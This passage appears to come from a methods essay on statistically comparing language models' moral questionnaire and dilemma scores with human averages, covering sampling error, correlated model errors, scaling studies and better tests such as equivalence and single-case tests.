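The shared human sample also creates misleading patterns across questions. With 116 questions, about six of the human intervals will miss the population average. On those six, models that match people will tend to fall outside the interval together and on the same side. Nearly all models will then appear to agree with people in general but diverge on a handful of topics, and someone will find a plausible explanation for what those topics have in common. Putting those six questions to a new human sample would test whether the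 divergence is real.

Some results are much too large to be explained by chance. In the Ohio State comparison, two OpenAI models differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of 60 situations. Chance would produce three such differences at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and about ten at 17 percent.

### The closest of many models

Researchers and companies want to know which model is closest to people. The model with the smallest measured gap is likely to have been lucky as well as close, so its measured gap will usually be smaller than its true gap.

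Suppose that every model's true average is 0.5 points above the human average, which we know exactly, and that the models' scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.3, near the upper estimate for Llama-3-70B. With five models, the median size of the smallest measured gap is about 0.18 points. With 20 models it is 0.05, and with 50 it is 0.02. Researchers could then correctly report that the best model scored "within 0.05 points of human judgment", even though its true gap was ten times as large. If they tested that model again, its expected gap would be 0.5.

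The human sample's error adds to the problem, because the winner is only the model closest to the people who took part. GPT-4 has the beneficence score closest to the human average of 3.65, but it would lose to Llama-3-70B if that average were above 3.825, and to Gemini Pro 1.5 if it were below 3.395. If the population average is 3.65, a new sample of 25 people would produce a different winner 38 percent of the time, even with the models' scores held fixed. With 282 people, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

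Another model may still come closest to a larger sample from a different population. The average of the 15,420 people in Latin America was 3.88, closer to Llama's 4.01 than to GPT-4's 3.64. To estimate fairly how far the closest model is from people, researchers need new answers from that model, preferably to new wordings, and new people to compare it with.

### Why 20 models are not 20 confirmations

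Ten of the 11 model averages for instrumental harm in the Greatest Good Benchmark are below the human average. If each model were an independent draw, equally likely to score above or below the human average, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1 percent of the time. The split alone does not establish that language models in general reject instrumental harm more than people do.

But the models are related. Developers train them on overlapping text, fine-tune them with similar methods, and sometimes build one model from another or train it on another's output. If these shared causes lower one model's score, they probably lower the others' too. This weakens the inference from these 11 models to models in general. It doesn't undermine the finding for any single model, since Gemini Pro 1.5's harm score of 1.53, for example, is far below the human average whatever the other models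 score.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the analysis allowed for company and architecture, which suggests that shared errors won't disappear as models improve.

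Their third test is closer to a comparison with a human average. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a human rating is too high, subtracting it makes every model's error too low, so the errors correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. The same thing happens when researchers measure 20 models' distances from one human average.

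The formula for the design effect, used earlier for several answers from one person, also shows how many independent models a group is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for groups of models that evaluate other models' answers, assuming that all pairs are equally correlated.

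Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so the reference was human opinion here too. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, 20 models would be worth 2.4 and 50 would be worth 2.5.

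Difficult questions explain only a small part of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06. Changing the prompt or temperature barely affected the original correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong 9 percent of the time. If equally accurate models made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

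People's answers are not fully independent by this measure either. Across three datasets, Kohli estimated that ten human answers per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models.

The numbers are similar for other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. That result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes because the correlation is between the models' answers, not their errors, and five accurate models would also agree on which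 packages are relevant.

The evidence from open-ended writing is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured the similarity of their answers with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline.

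Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried to supply a fairer comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. When Jiang and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model, 61 percent of pairs exceeded that threshold, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Neither paper has a usable set of human answers, and people asked for a metaphor about time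 might often choose a river too.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the moral judgments of three frontier models directly with those of human annotators. The models agreed with each other on final labels slightly more often than the annotators did, and the difference was larger for their reasons. When they judged an act wrong, the models and annotators selected the moral principles it violated from a list of ten. In everyday cases, the overlap between two models' selections averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between a model and an annotator.

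*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a similar concentration in written reasons. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6 percent of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. The study also combined several models into a "council" and compared the shares of people and models that gave each judgment. The average difference was 0.22 for the council and 0.25 for the best single models. If the models' errors had been independent, combining the models should have reduced the difference more.

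None of these studies measures the effective number of models for average scores on a moral questionnaire, so Kohli's figure of about two is only a rough guide. If the 11 harm averages had a correlation of 0.39 with one another, they would provide as much information as 2.2 independent models. Two independent models would fall on the same side of the human average half the time by chance, so the lopsided split would be weak evidence about models in general.

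Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. In Kohli's data, models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different ones (0.44 compared with 0.39), and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, Kirgis found that models from the same company had similar moral profiles, which suggests that a second model from one company adds less than a first model from another.

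## What studies conclude about models moving toward or away from humans

Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models move toward or away from people as the models get larger. Kirgis found that larger and more capable models are further from people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models are closer.

A third study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models that agree with people on a plain dilemma also respond as people do when the details change. Its data also help explain why the other two studies' conclusions differ.

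| | Kirgis | Takemoto | Sauter and Schirmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, from six companies | 75 configurations, 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters | 22 |
| Questions | 116 moral violations, rated 0 to 4 | Up to 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas | 20 dilemmas, each in four versions |
| People | One sample of Americans | 40 million decisions from 233 countries | 132 volunteers, mostly young Europeans |
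| Main result | Larger models are further from people | Distance falls by 21 percent per tenfold increase in size | Agreement on plain dilemmas doesn't guarantee human-like shifts |

### The three results

Kirgis's questions are based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. The theory explains people's moral judgments by a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. In one loyalty question, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did on average, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty.

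In a separate analysis, Kirgis used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the models' answers varied most, then plotted the models and the human average along the first two. Smaller and earlier models were mostly nearer the human average, as were the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further away.

This is fairly weak evidence of a trend. Kirgis read it off the plot, without a fitted line or a significance test. He claims it for every company in his introduction, but for "almost all" in his results section. DeepSeek and xAI have only two models each. The plot also shows only two of the dimensions, which can make models look closer to people than they are, some more than others. He describes his results as preliminary.

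In the first analysis, he puts 95 percent intervals around the differences between models and people, and he subtracts the human averages as if they were exact. If he calculated the intervals in the usual way, from how much the differences vary between questions, they already include error in the human averages that is independent between questions, but not errors that affect many questions at once, such as those from a sample that happened to include unusually strict people.

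If 100 people rated all the loyalty questions and their personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.6, the human loyalty average would be uncertain by ±0.12. An interval of ±0.20 around a model's difference would then have to widen to ±0.23. With 25 people, the interval would have to widen to ±0.32. Some small differences would no longer be significant, but a gap of half a point still would be.

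Error in the human average can also change which of two models appears closer to people, as it could in the Greatest Good Benchmark. Suppose the average loyalty rating is 2.4 for a small model, 2.1 for a large model and 2.6 for the human sample. The large model is actually closer only if the true human average is below 2.25, the midpoint between the two models. With 100 people, a sampling error that large is very unlikely, but another population could easily have a lower average. Kirgis warns that one sample of survey respondents is a poor basis for strong conclusions about alignment.

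Takemoto's study does have a fitted line. His dilemmas come from the Moral Machine experiment, and he reduced each model's choices to nine numbers, one for each factor that varied, such as age, species or the number of people at risk. Each number is the average change in the probability of a choice when that factor changes. For humans over pets, it is about 0.6 among people. If m₁ to m₉ are a model's numbers and h₁ to h₉ the human ones, the distance is

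D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

This distance was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Increasing the parameters tenfold would therefore reduce the distance by about 21 percent, and halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters.

Model size explained half of the variation in distance from human judgments (R² = 0.50, on a logarithmic scale). Individual models typically fell above or below the fitted line by a factor of about 1.24, roughly the effect of a tenfold difference in size. If one model is ten times as large as another, the smaller one will therefore be closer to human judgments about one time in four.

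The largest models were also not very close to people. If the published coefficients measure size in billions of parameters, as the paper's supplementary tables do, they imply a distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. A model that missed each of the nine human values by about 0.24 would be at a distance of 0.7. A model that chose at random would score zero on all nine. Such a model would be 1.1 to 1.2 from people, based on the human values for the same kind of dilemma in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). So the smallest models seem to have been further from people than a model choosing at random, and part of the trend is that larger models stopped being worse than random.

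After accounting for model size and whether a model reasoned at length before answering, Takemoto found that release date made no detectable difference to how far models were from human judgments. He is cautious about this because 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Still, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 percent closer to humans to 20 percent further away per year, so any improvement from newer training alone is probably small.

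The 2024 study of 52 models also found that larger open models were closer to people, but that updates had mixed effects. The update from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 brought Sonnet closer and took Haiku further away. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7). The human value is 0.1, so this reversal only reduced the model's distance from people on that factor from 0.8 to 0.6.

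Sauter and Schirmer sorted the answers to each plain dilemma into three categories by the share that favored breaking the moral rule: more than 60 percent, less than 40 percent, or in between. The models' answers fell in the same category as people's on 6 to 13 of the 20 dilemmas. The other versions of the dilemmas added consequences, emotional detail or a close relationship, and the researchers correlated the resulting shifts in the models' answers with the shifts in people's.

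OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral 7B, matched people on only seven plain dilemmas, but its shifts in judgment correlated with people's at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotional detail. GPT-4.1 matched people on ten, with correlations of −0.12 and 0.15. On average, people shifted most when a close relationship was involved, while most models shifted most in response to consequences.

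Agreement on plain dilemmas partly predicts a model's shift correlations. Across the 22 models in the published table, a model's number of matches correlates at about 0.6 with the average of its three shift correlations. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge in their appendix that the two often go together.

Noise in the human survey also limits how high the shift correlations can be. Each human share is based on about 33 answers, so even a model whose shifts exactly matched the whole population's would be expected to reach correlations of only about 0.65 for emotional detail and 0.7 for relationships. The limit is lower for consequences, because chance could explain most of the variation in people's shifts. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model reacts differently from people.

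### Why the directions differ

The two studies of model size measured different moral judgments. Loyalty explains most of the horizontal spread in Kirgis's plot, but none of the nine Moral Machine factors measures it. Kirgis's questions don't include choices between killing one person and killing five. The same model could therefore move closer to human judgments on one set of questions and further from them on the other.

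The choice of human population also matters, especially for Kirgis. He cites earlier research finding that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives value all the foundations more equally. His more capable models put more weight on care, fairness and liberty, and less on loyalty and authority, so they might be getting closer to a sample of liberals. Takemoto's human sample is so large that sampling error hardly matters, but most participants came from Western countries, and he notes that the trend could differ for other cultures.

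The distance measures also treat errors differently. Kirgis's average differences keep their sign, so a model that rates half of the loyalty violations a point too harshly and the other half a point too leniently has a difference of zero. Takemoto squares the differences between the nine numbers, so they can't cancel out, and one large miss counts for more than several small ones. His measure also penalises a model for holding a human preference more strongly than people do. For example, GPT-4's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups were both above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people.

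Takemoto's models also cover a much wider range of sizes. Only three models on Kirgis's list, all from Meta, have a size in their names, ranging from 17 to 405 billion parameters. Takemoto's line predicts a reduction of only 27 percent over that range, which could easily be missed with only three models.

The most important difference may be between size and release date, because Kirgis's larger models are mostly also newer. Sauter and Schirmer's table allows a rough check. It gives each model's mean error on the plain dilemmas, which is the average gap between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that broke the rule. These are the results for six older models and their successors, which are similar in size wherever the size is public:

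| Older and newer model | Matches with people, of 20 | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 → 7 | 25 → 34 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen3 8B | 8 → 9 | 30 → 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 9 | 26 → 33 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 → 8 | 24 → 32 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 13 → 8 | 27 → 35 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | 10 → 9 | 37 → 41 |

All six newer models are further from people by mean error. This fits Sauter and Schirmer's observation that newer releases from most companies are more reluctant to break moral rules, since the people in their survey chose to break those rules 57 percent of the time.

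Larger models of the same generation tend to be closer to humans. The mean error falls from 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 28 for the 70B model, and from 46 for Qwen3 4B to 38 for the 8B model, but it rises from 26 for Mistral 7B to 35 for the larger Mixtral. In the Greatest Good Benchmark, Llama 3 showed a similar effect of model size on impartial beneficence.

So both conclusions could be right, because more parameters may bring models closer to people while training changes between releases take them further away. Takemoto's analysis separates the two effects, whereas Kirgis's plot combines them. This explanation is tentative, because all the comparisons in the table use the same 20 dilemmas and the same small human sample, and the models are related.

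### Counting models instead of measuring distances

Researchers who count how many models fall inside a human confidence interval can easily miss a trend or find one that isn't there. In an invented example, 100 people average 4.0 on a seven-point question, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 4.3. Two companies each release four models at a time.

| Release | Scores | Inside the band | Average distance |
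|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first | 5.8, 6.0, 6.0, 6.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Company A, second | 5.1, 5.2, 5.2, 5.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Company A, third | 4.4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Company B, first | 3.6, 3.6, 4.4, 4.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Company B, second | 3.8, 4.2, 4.4, 5.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Company B, third | 3.8, 4.2, 4.2, 6.2 | 3 | 0.7 |

Company A's models move three quarters of the way to the human average, but the number inside the human confidence interval stays at zero. Company B's number rises from zero to three, although those three models barely moved and its fourth moved far away from the human average. The average distance reflects A's progress and B's outlier, but it hides the small improvement in B's other models. With so few models, it's best to plot each one's distance.

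The same thing happens in the table of real models. For the first three pairs, the number of matches stays the same or rises by one while the mean error grows by 7 to 9 points. Suppose 62 percent of people would break a rule. A model that moves from 65 to 95 percent still counts as a match, although its error has grown from 3 to 33 points.

The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o mini has the most matches of the 22 models but only the seventh-smallest mean error. Llama 2 7B is tied for the fewest matches but has the second-smallest mean error.

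Llama 2 probably did well on mean error because its scores were often near 50 percent. It refused or gave an invalid answer far more often than the other models, and Sauter and Schirmer entered 50 percent whenever a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question. On 12 of the 20 dilemmas, between 30 and 70 percent of people would break the rule, so a score of 50 percent is at most 20 points off on those dilemmas. A small error on a dilemma that divides people can therefore reflect either indecision or human-like judgment.

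### Whether closer means better

Takemoto argues for using human preferences as a standard because, where several reasonable views coexist, measuring how strongly people hold each preference is more informative than labeling one answer correct. People also have to live with these systems' decisions, and a self-driving car that weighed lives in a way almost nobody endorsed would impose values the public never chose. But Takemoto acknowledges that researchers still need to show that a smaller distance from human preferences means better judgment in practice.

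His own measure gives a reason for doubt, because the human numbers include a preference for sparing people of high social status (about 0.3) and physically fit people (about 0.2). Many people would consider a car fairer if it ignored both, but that car would be at least √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 from the human average, even if it matched people exactly on the other seven factors. That is about half the distance implied for the largest models.

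Snoswell and colleagues object to scoring models by whether their verdicts match people's. They want models to be reasonable, which they define as giving verdicts within an acceptable range, justifying them with adequate reasons, treating similar cases alike, and making only reasonable mistakes. Closeness to an average is weak evidence of any of these except perhaps the first. When a dilemma divides people evenly, both answers may be acceptable, and a model need not give each one half the time.

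They also point out that combined human judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose two of three people think an act causes harm, and two of the three think acts causing such harm are wrong, but only one person believes both. Only that person has grounds to condemn the act, so a model that matched the majority on every question would accept both premises but not the conclusion.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who made that criticism, also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, which compares predicting moral verdicts to predicting people's answers in mathematics. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would also reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger. The study tested six models' moral competence in two experiments. Members of the public compared pairs of responses to moral scenarios and judged, among other things, which one better identified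 the morally relevant features.

The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, and no model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any task. The fitted results imply that GPT-4o's list of relevant features would beat a person's about 58 percent of the time. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. Its fitted results imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat a person only about 41 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

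This supports the view that standard scenarios make the task too easy by pointing out what matters. But the evidence has limits beyond the age of the models. The researchers picked the best of several human responses to each scenario, and acknowledge that differences in style may have affected the ratings. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people. Either philosophers have no advantage on such cases, or they have one that the public doesn't recognise, in which case these ratings are a doubtful measure of competence.

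Lazar has since argued, with Zhu, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) that some of the pessimism was overdone. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics (lists of points that a good analysis should cover). On 100 of these dilemmas, the open-ended answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 68 to 72 percent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics instead, the models' rubrics included 84 to 89 percent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. A model may therefore be able to identify a consideration that it leaves out of its answer.

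The researchers also found flaws in the human rubrics. In 44 percent of cases, these broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and correcting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. The researchers also compared rubrics from each of 11 models with the same human rubrics on 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. The exact figures may not be fully reliable, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique and its own rubrics had the highest ratio of unique model points to unique human ones.

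Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the earlier scores underestimated models' knowledge. It is less clear whether models can use that knowledge well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86 percent of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Llama's open-ended answers scored only 54 percent. Listing relevant points therefore seems much easier than working them into a sound answer, and Zhu and Lazar treat these as different tasks. They also used carefully prepared dilemmas, so their results don't show whether models can pick out what matters from a noisy description.

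A large unexplained divergence is worth detecting even if closeness is a poor measure of moral competence. Snoswell and colleagues' first requirement is that verdicts fall within an acceptable range, and a verdict that almost nobody shares may well fall outside it. PaLM 2, an old Google model, tended to save the smaller group in the driverless-car dilemmas (−0.3, compared with 0.7 for people). Anyone considering such a model for use in a car would want to know why it made those choices.

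Models can also react much more or much less strongly than people to changes in context. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the consequences moved people moderately toward breaking the rule, while some models went from never breaking it to always breaking it. In another dilemma, a military order to stand down puts civilians at risk. All three added elements moved people a great deal but hardly moved the models, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions.

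Some divergences will be harmless, or even deliberate. Kirgis suggests that the models he tested may rate disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. If further tests confirmed this, people could debate whether developers had given honesty too much weight over loyalty. Other divergences will be artefacts of the test, such as when unbalanced answer labels make a model seem to value pets above people.

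A divergence between a model and people is most informative when people largely agree. If 95 percent of people give one answer and a model always gives the other, only 5 percent of people share its view. If people are evenly divided, a model that always picks one side differs from the human rate by 50 percentage points, but half of people still agree with it.

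## Tests that answer the question better

The human confidence interval is a rough test of whether a model's score is near the population average, and readers often use it to answer other questions too. Each question has a better test, and several of these tests predate language models.

| Question | Test | What it needs | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model's average close enough to the human one? | Two one-sided tests | Both averages, their standard errors and an equivalence margin | "Close enough" or "not shown to be close" | The verdict depends on the margin |
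| Would the model pass for one person? | Single-case test or percentile rank | Individual people's scores | How unusual the score would be for a person | Nearly any score passes if people disagree widely |
| Does the model reproduce human disagreement? | Distribution distance | The share of people who gave each answer to each question | A distance, with 0 for identical shares | Small samples inflate the distance |
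| Does the model predict a group's answers as well as a member of the group does? | Alternative annotator test | At least three people who answered the same 50 to 100 questions | The proportion of people the model beats | Middling answers do best |

### Is the average close enough?

An ordinary significance test can't show that two averages are close, because it can miss a real difference when the sample is small. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by at least the equivalence margin, and it finds them equivalent only if the data rule this out.

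The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration set out in 1987 for comparing drugs. If the gap is the model's average minus the human average, the researcher calculates

t₁ = (gap + margin) / standard error of the gap

t₂ = (margin − gap) / standard error of the gap

A large t₁ rules out a model average that is too low by the margin or more, and a large t₂ rules out one that is too high by the margin or more. With large samples, both must exceed about 1.65. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The level is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error on its own side.

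On beneficence in the Greatest Good Benchmark, the 282 people averaged 3.65 with a standard deviation of 1.20, and GPT-4 averaged 3.64 with a standard deviation of 0.96 over 300 calls. If those calls are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.20²/282 + 0.96²/300) ≈ 0.090. With a margin of 0.5 points, t₁ is 5.4 and t₂ is 5.6, so GPT-4 passes easily.

Llama-3-70B averaged 4.01 with a standard deviation of 1.75, which gives a gap of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.124. Its t₁ is 6.9, but its t₂ is only 1.1, so the test doesn't show that Llama's average is within half a point of the human average. An ordinary test on the same figures finds a significant difference.

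A model can also differ significantly from people and still be close enough. GPT-3.5's harm score is an example:

| Score | Gap | 90 percent interval for the gap | Differs from people? | Shown to be within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, beneficence | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, harm | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3-70B, beneficence | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 | Yes | No |
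| Llama-3-70B, if its 300 calls count as 30 | 0.36 | −0.19 to 0.91 | No | No |

The bottom row shows how much the results depend on the calls being independent. If repeated runs of a prompt always agreed, we could conclude nothing about Llama in either direction. GPT-4 would still pass, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.31, but GPT-3.5's harm score would not.

Equivalence tests also remove the incentive to survey fewer people, because a smaller human sample widens the interval for the gap and makes the test harder to pass. If the human average and standard deviation stayed the same, GPT-4 would narrowly pass with 25 people and fail with ten.

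A researcher can use this to decide how many people to survey. Suppose a model's true average equals the human average and its score has almost no noise. The survey then needs about 50 people to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the two averages are within 0.5 points of each other, and about 200 people for a margin of 0.25 points.

Corrections for testing many models also work better here than with Dunnett's test, because they make closeness harder to claim. With a Bonferroni correction for all 25 averages in the benchmark, both t values must exceed about 2.9. GPT-4's beneficence score and Mistral 7B's harm score still pass, but GPT-3.5's harm score no longer does.

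### Choosing the margin

The margin matters more than anything else in this test. Without a correction, one of the 25 averages passes with a margin of 0.23 points, three pass with 0.5, and ten pass with 1.0. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the scores can therefore reach almost any conclusion.

Marraffini and colleagues used their one-point margin only to compare the original statements with the new ones. Only Falcon 7B's harm score failed that comparison, rising from 3.89 to 4.69 (p = 0.14). When they compared models with people, they set no margin and tested only for differences.

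Drug regulators generally accept a generic drug if the 90 percent confidence interval for its absorption, relative to the original drug, lies between 80 and 125 percent. Moral questionnaires have no agreed margin, so researchers have to justify their own.

One starting point is the 0.23-point gap between the 282 people and the Latin American sample. Half a point is about twice that gap and about 0.4 human standard deviations. A model would raise its average by half a point if it moved half of its questionnaire ratings up by one option.

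The intended use can justify a margin more directly. If a charity wants a model to forecast public opinion, and would run the same campaign whether the true average was 3.2 or 4.1, an error of half a point does little harm. A model that advises hospitals might need a much smaller margin. Researchers can't justify a margin by saying that their sample was too small to support a narrower one.

Even with a good margin, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the gap for each statement is worth reporting too.

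### Would the model pass for one person?

Neuropsychologists often need to know whether one patient's test score is abnormal when they have only a small group of healthy people for comparison. In 1998, John Crawford and David Howell proposed a t-test for this situation:

t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here x is the single score, m and s are the average and standard deviation of the comparison group, and n is the number of people in it. The researcher compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root represents how much individuals vary around the average, and the 1/n represents the uncertainty about the average. The human band includes only the 1/n, so it excludes most people.

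Gemma's beneficence score of 6.14 was the highest in the benchmark. With 282 people, t = 2.49 / (1.20 × 1.002) ≈ 2.07, so about 4 percent of people would score at least that far from the average in either direction. With ten people and the same average and standard deviation, t is 1.98, below the 2.26 needed for significance. A researcher who ignored the small sample of ten and used 1.96 standard deviations as the cut-off would wrongly flag about 9 percent of ordinary people instead of 5 percent.

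The formula also gives a proper individual range for a small sample. With ten people, the upper limit for beneficence is 6.5, and with 282 it is 6.0. Surveying thousands more people would hardly change the limit.

Medical laboratories use the same idea in their reference intervals. They test a group of healthy people, often at least 120, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results. A doctor compares a patient's blood sodium with that range. If the doctor used a confidence interval around the healthy average instead, most healthy patients would look ill. With 120 people, a laboratory can take the limits directly from the ranked results without assuming a bell curve. This method would also suit a questionnaire whose scores can't go below 1 or above 7.

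But laboratories choose healthy people, while an online survey includes whoever took part. Some respondents click at random or hold very unusual views, which widens the range.

A pass is also weak evidence, especially when several scores are tested one at a time. Gemini Pro 1.0's scores of 5.82 for beneficence and 1.65 for harm are each within the individual range, but the combination is more unusual. If both scores follow bell curves with the correlation of 0.14 that Kahane and colleagues found, only about 5 percent of people would have a pair of scores at least that far from the human averages.

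Averaging also helps the model. A person fills in the questionnaire once, but each model's score averages six wordings and ten runs, which removes noise that remains in the person's score. It would be fairer to treat each complete run as one respondent and report how many runs pass.

### Percentile rank

A percentile rank doesn't assume that ratings follow a bell curve. In the survey of 25 people about lying to a friend, 21 people gave a rating below 6, three answered 6 and one answered 7. If half of the ties are counted as below the model, a model that answers 6 is at the 90th percentile. Each person accounts for four percentile points, so a rank based on 25 people is fairly coarse.

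Skorski and Landowska's *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) ranked models among human annotators, though on a different task. The annotators marked which moral values, such as care or loyalty, a text expressed. There was no answer key, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels from all the annotations, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. They treated each model as an extra annotator and calculated its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on texts that express a value and its accuracy on texts that don't. The models typically ranked in the top quarter.

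These ranks depend on who the annotators were. DeepSeek-V3 detected fairness about equally well in tweets (81 percent) and news articles (82 percent), but it ranked at the 71st percentile among the 23 trained annotators of the tweets and at the 85th among the 654 crowd workers who labelled the news. Only six people coded the Reddit comments, so a model's rank there could change only in steps of 14 percentile points.

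A high rank in that study means a model was more accurate than most annotators. For a moral opinion, a rank at the 90th percentile only means the model agrees with the statement more than most people do, and the most typical position is the 50th percentile.

### Does the model reproduce human disagreement?

Measuring disagreement requires the full set of answers. Total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to move) has the formula

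½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

where p₁ is the share of people who gave answer 1 and q₁ is the model's share. It ignores the order of the answers, so a rating that is one point off counts the same as one that is six points off. Earth mover's distance also counts how far the answers would have to move. To calculate it, the researcher takes the share of answers at or below each rating, for people and for the model, and adds up the differences.

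These are the results for some invented models that answered the question about lying to a friend, where people averaged 4.0:

| Model's answers | Average | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 3, half 5 | 4.0 | 0.52 | 0.6 points |
| Always 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.2 points |
| Half 1, half 7 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 1.8 points |
| Always 6 | 6.0 | 0.88 | 2.1 points |

Total variation distance barely distinguishes a model that always answers 4 from one that always answers 6, so earth mover's distance is better for ratings.

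Both distances are hard to interpret without a human comparison, because small samples from the same population also differ. Two groups of 25 people drawn from a population with these answers would have a total variation distance of roughly 0.26 between them by chance. A report should therefore give a model's distance beside the distance between two groups of people of the same size.

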